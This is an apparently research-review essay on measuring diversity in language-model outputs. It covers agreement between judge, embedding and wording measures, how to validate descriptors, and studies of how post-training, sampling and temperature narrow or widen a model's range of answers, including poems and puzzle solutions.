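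| | Averages for the 60 combinations | Outputs for the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty: judge and embeddings | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Novelty: judge and shared wording | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Diversity: judge and embeddings | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Diversity: judge and shared wording | 0.55 | 0.43 |

The measures agree better on averages than on single outputs. This difference is much larger for novelty than for diversity, where agreement is moderate for both. Within each model and set of prompts, the judge and embeddings rank about 82% of pairs of methods in the same order, so a paper that used only one of these measures could report the wrong winner fairly often.

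Averaging explains much of the contrast. Suppose two measures both record the true difference between methods, with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and each adds its own random error, with variance $\sigma_e^2$. The correlation between their averages over $n$ outputs is

$$\rho_n = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}$$

If the errors have four times the variance of the true differences, the correlation between two measures is 0.2 for single outputs but 0.96 for averages over 100 outputs. Two measures that are poor on single outputs can therefore correlate strongly when methods are compared by their averages.

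Chen and colleagues argue that noise can't explain the disagreements, because each measure gave nearly the same averages on two random halves of the prompts. That test shows that the averages are stable, but a judge's rating of a single output could still be quite noisy.

Averaging removes only errors that vary in direction across outputs. If a method makes a model reword every answer, a measure that is sensitive to wording will err in the same direction each time, and more data won't correct it. This is why the results of Chen and colleagues are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues. The sampling methods had average diversity ratings from 1.8 to 3.4 on a five-point scale, and differences that large tend to affect both wording and ideas. Training on a measure, by contrast, rewards any change that raises the score, including changes to wording alone.

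The measures based on shared wording also nearly reached their maximum at a judge rating of 2 or 3, while embedding distances kept rising at higher ratings. Like the measures in the maths study, the wording-based measures separate repetitive sets from varied ones but are poor at comparing sets that are already varied.

The same caution applies to human checks that use only a few very different batches, because a measure can rank such batches well and still group many individual answers wrongly. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.92 between an automatic measure and the number of clusters that people found. The comparison used ten batches, including some from a single model and others from a mixture of ten models with assigned personas.

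Judges also disagree about diversity. Chen and colleagues had five judge models rate the same 95 sets of ten responses. Their agreement was 0.39 for diversity and 0.65 for the novelty of single responses, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Gemini 3 Flash, the main judge in the study, gave diversity ratings 0.6 to 1.2 points higher than the others and agreed with them least. All the responses came from one method, so there was less real variation for the judges to agree on. Chen and colleagues add that judges' ratings can be wrong even when they agree.

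### How to check a descriptor

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* concludes that nobody has validated a measure of how similar ideas are at the scale at which researchers now use such measures. An evaluator can still test a descriptor on a sample of the outputs it will sort. The tests above suggest the following procedure.

1. Write down what counts as a difference, and have at least two people label pairs of outputs as the same or different. Pairs are safer than general ratings of variety, because *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests that people may give lower diversity ratings to badly written stories even when they differ. Report wrong merges and wrong splits separately. The sample should also be large enough. An agreement of 85% on 80 pairs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 76% to 91%, while 300 pairs would narrow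 that to about four points either way.

2. Reword outputs without changing their kind, and check that they stay in the same group. Vary the notation, length and layout too. Do this to pairs of different kinds as well as pairs of the same kind, so that the comparison is fair.

3. Make changes that should alter the result while keeping the wording as similar as possible. "Lower the thermostat at night" and "lower the blinds at night" differ by one word but are different advice. For a measure of whole sets, add one kind at a time, because success at telling one from two does not carry over to two against three. Include some scrambled text, which should not score as more varied.

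4. Repeat the grouping with a judge from another developer, or with another embedding model, and read the items on which the two disagree. Similar overall accuracy is not enough, as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed with their different mistakes on the same 80 pairs. Judges also tend to prefer text that resembles their own, so the second judge should not be the model that wrote the outputs.

5. If the descriptor will guide training or a search, test it again on what comes out. A quality-diversity search also puts pressure on a descriptor, because it can fill empty cells with misclassified items. Keep one judge out of the process, and compare its results with those of the judge inside, using a run without the diversity reward as the null. Then have people label a fresh sample of pairs from the end of the run, because labels collected at the start can't reveal errors that the model or the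 search has learned to exploit.

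## What training and sampling do to a model's range

*Pretraining* on a huge collection of text produces a base language model, and *post-training* turns it into an assistant. Post-training often has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

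The early evidence concerned reinforcement learning from human feedback, which scores outputs with a model trained on people's preferences. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that this training made summaries less diverse, both among repeated answers to one prompt and across prompts. But the same study found no meaningful difference in diversity when models followed general instructions, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that supervised and reward-based training affect the variety of next-token predictions and the variety of finished outputs in different ways.

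### Which stage narrows the model

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity after each stage for 13 versions of Olmo 3. They sampled 16 answers per prompt across 15 tasks, at a temperature of 0.6. Their main measure was the average cosine distance between embeddings of the final answers. The "Think" versions write out their reasoning before answering, and their fine-tuning data came from just two other models. The "Instruct" versions answer directly, and their data came from a wider range of sources. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained.

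| After | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 62% |
| Preference training | 34% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data influence the stage of training at which a model loses diversity. The Think model lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning, while the Instruct model lost much of its diversity in preference training.

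But Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think version that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model, so it raised diversity from 38% to 62%. The broader data may have restored some variety, or retraining a narrowed model on almost any new data may do so. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Fine-tuning the base model separately on each dataset would be a cleaner test.

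Another six versions were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model and kept 93% of its diversity on average. This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless to diversity, because these versions had improved little. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K maths problems in one attempt, about as many as the base model and far fewer than Think.

The loss was in meaning rather than wording. On story prompts, Think's embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of how varied its word sequences were rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A judge model preferred the trained model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so readers might accept the lower diversity. On questions about contested topics, embedding diversity fell by 78%, but a classifier still found more contradiction than agreement between Think's answers. Karouzos and colleagues can't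 tell whether these contradictions reflect different points of view or incoherence.

They also made Think skip its reasoning. Accuracy dropped on most tasks, but diversity hardly changed, so they conclude that changes at inference time alone cannot fix the problem. They base this broad conclusion on one kind of change, and an earlier experiment with a different change had a better result.

### Eight people and eight answers

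In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang and colleagues compared people's answers to 100 open-ended prompts with those of three models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro). Eight of the paper's authors answered each prompt, and each model answered it eight times. The researchers counted distinct answers with a classifier they had trained, and found that the people's answers were more varied than the models' independent answers. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, the eight people named eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid.

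Rewording the prompts or telling the models to give unique answers helped only a little. But all three models roughly matched the people when the researchers asked for a different answer with the earlier ones still in the conversation. These models are now old.

Zhang et al. expect the public's answers to vary more than those of eight colleagues from one institution, so their baseline probably understates human variety. They also note that one person would likely name the same car every time, so the comparison is about the variety a group of users gets, not whether a model has fewer ideas than a person.

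### Puzzles with known solution types

Embeddings and classifiers can both misjudge which answers differ. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) avoids such mistakes with ModeBench, a set of five kinds of puzzle, each with several correct solutions. The program that checks an answer also identifies its solution type. In one puzzle, the model must write an expression that uses 3, 6 and 9 to make 18. The program counts 3 + 6 + 9 and 6 × 9 ÷ 3 as different types, but 6 × 9 ÷ 3 and 9 × 6 ÷ 3 as the same type.

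The diversity measure is the probability that two correct answers are of different types, which is 1 minus the sum of the types' squared shares. Unlike the number of solutions found, it doesn't go up just because a model is right more often.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on each kind of puzzle with three reinforcement learning methods, and ran each combination five times. They tested it on 128 new puzzles of each kind, with 32 answers per puzzle. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. On a task that required short Python functions, the model solved 73 of the puzzles in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after training with one of the methods. The diversity averages include only puzzles with at least two correct answers, so part of any change may come from a different set of puzzles qualifying after training.

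One type of correct answer came to dominate even though all correct answers earned the same reward. d'Aliberti and colleagues explain this with a feedback loop. A type that is slightly more common at the start appears in more of the model's attempts, so training reinforces it more often and makes it more common still. A rare type eventually stops appearing, so it gets no reinforcement.

Their remedy stores one correct example of each solution type the model has found, as an archive keeps one elite per cell, and trains the model on all of them equally. A model with half a billion parameters trained this way solved 90% more puzzles within eight attempts than one trained with a standard method, and its effective number of solution types was 1.9 times as high. Rewording an answer could not create a new type here, whereas bonuses for different wording or embeddings had failed to preserve distinct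 approaches in Lee and colleagues' maths experiments.

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven much larger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, without training them. They were right 99.1% of the time on the first three difficulty levels, but their average diversity was only 0.232, equivalent to about 1.3 equally common solution types. Further attempts added little. In 512 attempts at each Python puzzle, GPT-5.6 Sol found between one and four types on average, out of several hundred.

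The Python puzzles also show that an exact descriptor can be artificial. One puzzle requires a function that returns a factor of each of the numbers 18, 82, 91 and 93, other than 1 and the number itself. 18 has four such factors and the others have two each, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 types of answer. A sensible programmer would return the smallest factor every time, which is a single type. Most of the other types need an odd mixture of rules that nobody would want. The program can tell exactly which type an answer belongs to, but people still had to decide what counts as a type.

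The training prompts also asked for an answer with no explanation. Real requests for advice or stories have no such program to sort the answers, so the effect may differ in size for them.

### Why a better sampling rule may not be enough

If a model rarely gives some valid answers, changing how it picks tokens may not fix the problem. Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied 14 models and argue that the token probabilities themselves are badly calibrated in two ways.

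One fault is that a model can rank some invalid tokens above valid ones. Many sampling rules keep only the most probable tokens, and with such a ranking no cutoff can separate the valid tokens from the invalid ones. Suppose the top seven tokens are, in order, valid, valid, invalid, valid, invalid, invalid and valid. Keeping the top two avoids every invalid token but loses half of the valid ones. Keeping all seven includes every valid token but also admits three invalid ones.

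To test this, the researchers started with partial answers to ten *NoveltyBench* prompts and tried many possible next tokens. The model completed each answer with its most probable continuation, and a judge model decided whether the result was valid. Even the best cutoffs lost valid tokens or admitted invalid ones, and the trade-off got worse over the three successive tokens they examined. Larger models did only slightly better.

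Small losses compound over a long answer. If avoiding invalid tokens also excludes 10% of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, only $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ of the valid answers remain reachable.

The other fault is in the shape of the distribution, which has a few very probable tokens and a long tail of improbable ones. Setting the temperature to $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The table shows what this does to an invented distribution.

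| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One common valid token | 90% | 11% |
| Ten rare valid tokens, together | 5% | 8% |
| 1,000 invalid tokens, together | 5% | 81% |

The rare valid tokens gain three percentage points, while the invalid ones gain 76 because there are so many of them.

The argument about order applies only to rules that cut off a ranked list. It doesn't apply to asking the model for a different answer, because that changes the probabilities. The test may also exaggerate the practical harm of a loose cutoff, because it counts every retained token equally, while a real sampler seldom picks the least probable ones.

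Changing the model can also have drawbacks. *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) took six small models and amplified weights that seemed to matter for creative prompts but not for ordinary ones. People rated the modified models' ideas for using everyday objects as more original and surprising, but less useful.

### When a model is too varied

Banayeeanzade and colleagues treat all valid answers as equally desirable, which makes an even spread ideal in their framework, though it isn't ideal for many purposes. One *NoveltyBench* prompt asks the model to roll an imaginary 20-sided die. Eight rolls of a real die show about 6.7 different numbers on average, so a model that always gave eight different numbers would score higher for variety but simulate a die less accurately.

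Skobelev and colleagues therefore compare a model with a target distribution, such as people's answers to a survey. They calculate the probability that two independent answers match, $C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$ for the target and $C(q)$ for the model, and divide one by the other:

$$R = \frac{C(q)}{C(p)}$$

If $R$ is above 1, the model repeats itself more than the target does (mode collapse). If $R$ is below 1, the model is too varied (over-dispersion).

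Suppose 90% of people answer yes to a question, so $C(p) = 0.82$. A model that says yes 60% of the time has $C(q) = 0.52$ and $R = 0.63$. Increasing its variety would make it less like the people. If $b = q - p$ is the model's error for each answer, the gap is

$$C(q) - C(p) = \lVert b \rVert^2 + 2\,p \cdot b = 0.18 - 0.48 = -0.30$$

The squared term always increases repetition. The other term is negative here because the model has moved probability away from the popular answer. An imperfect model can therefore repeat itself too much or too little.

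A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that the model is right. If it said yes only 10% of the time, $R$ would be exactly 1 although the model had the majority backwards. Skobelev and colleagues prove a guarantee in the other direction:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The KL divergence on the right measures how poorly the model predicts the target's answers, and it is 0 for a perfect match. A model that predicts people's answers well must therefore repeat answers about as often as people do.

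The tests covered four instruction-tuned models with roughly two to four billion parameters. On questions from three social surveys, three of the four had a median $R$ between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning they repeated themselves more than people did. On programming problems, where $R$ was based on the similarity of program structure, it ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people did. Fine-tuning on people's answers moved ratios both above and below 1 closer to 1. The programming result covers only outputs that could be parsed as code.

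Supervised fine-tuning thus corrected diversity in this study, although it had removed 62% of Think's diversity. Supervised training teaches a model to reproduce the spread of its examples, and examples from two AI models probably vary much less than examples from thousands of people. This explanation fits both results, but the studies used different models, tasks and descriptors, so neither tests it directly.

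### A million poems

Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, studied variety across many prompts. Nineteen models wrote prompts for every combination of 15 poetic forms and 248 topics, and 16 open models wrote about 1.1 million poems in response. The main descriptor was vocabulary. For two poems by the same model in the same form and on the same topic, they divided the number of content words the poems shared by the total number of distinct content words across the two.

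Haiku were the most alike, with an average overlap of 0.159, and couplets the least, at 0.082. Overlap also varied by model, from 0.096 for OLMo 3.1 32B to 0.148 for the two smallest Qwen3 models. All 16 models used the word "light" in more than 40% of their poems, but some other words were common in only one model family. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%.

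The models also produced many rare rhymes. Each used at least 9,800 different rhyming pairs, but the most common 1% of pairs made up 31% to 50% of all rhymes. Matthews and Hamilton call this laziness, because the models have a large stock of rhymes but rarely use most of it.

The evidence for a large stock of rhymes is weaker than it seems, because many of the rare rhymes may come from the variety of the 248 prompt topics. A model might use different rhymes for prison and gardening but repeat the same ones in every poem about prison. Some of the pairs may also be accidental, since the method counts any rhyming line endings within two lines of each other.

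In a collection of 1,442 published poems by people, the top 1% of rhyme pairs made up only 12% of the rhymes. But each model wrote around 70,000 poems, and a larger collection accumulates more rare pairs. For example, the top 1% of 2,000 pairs is 20, while the top 1% of 20,000 is 200, which will cover a larger share of the rhymes even if the poets' habits are the same. Comparing the human collection with 1,442 poems from each model would be fairer. Matthews and Hamilton also conclude that models approach human diversity on rare or unusual prompts, but they report no analysis comparing rare prompts with common ones.

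### Results that survive a change of descriptor

Embeddings, a classifier trained on human labels and a program that identifies solution types all show post-trained models repeating a few kinds of answer, so that finding doesn't depend on one descriptor. Measures of wording are less consistent. Karouzos and colleagues found more varied word sequences after training, while the poems reuse the same words and openings. Both can be true because a set of poems can contain many different phrases and still mention light in most of them.

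There is also good evidence that rewarding only correct answers can reduce the number of ways a model solves a problem. d'Aliberti and colleagues found this using an exact program, and Lee and colleagues found it in maths using two judge models. By contrast, Think's diversity rose slightly during reinforcement learning when measured with embeddings. Think had already lost two thirds of its diversity by then, so it had little left to lose, but the difference could also come from the descriptor. Applying both kinds of descriptor to the same model versions would help settle this.

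The evidence for how much variety each training stage removes comes mainly from embedding-based measurements and one family of models. The evidence that larger models are less varied is even weaker. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemma 2 gave 5.66 different kinds of answer in ten responses at 2 billion parameters, 3.25 at 9 billion and 3.03 at 27 billion. But size did not reliably predict diversity on ModeBench, and among the models tested on poetry, the smallest Qwen3 models were the most repetitive.
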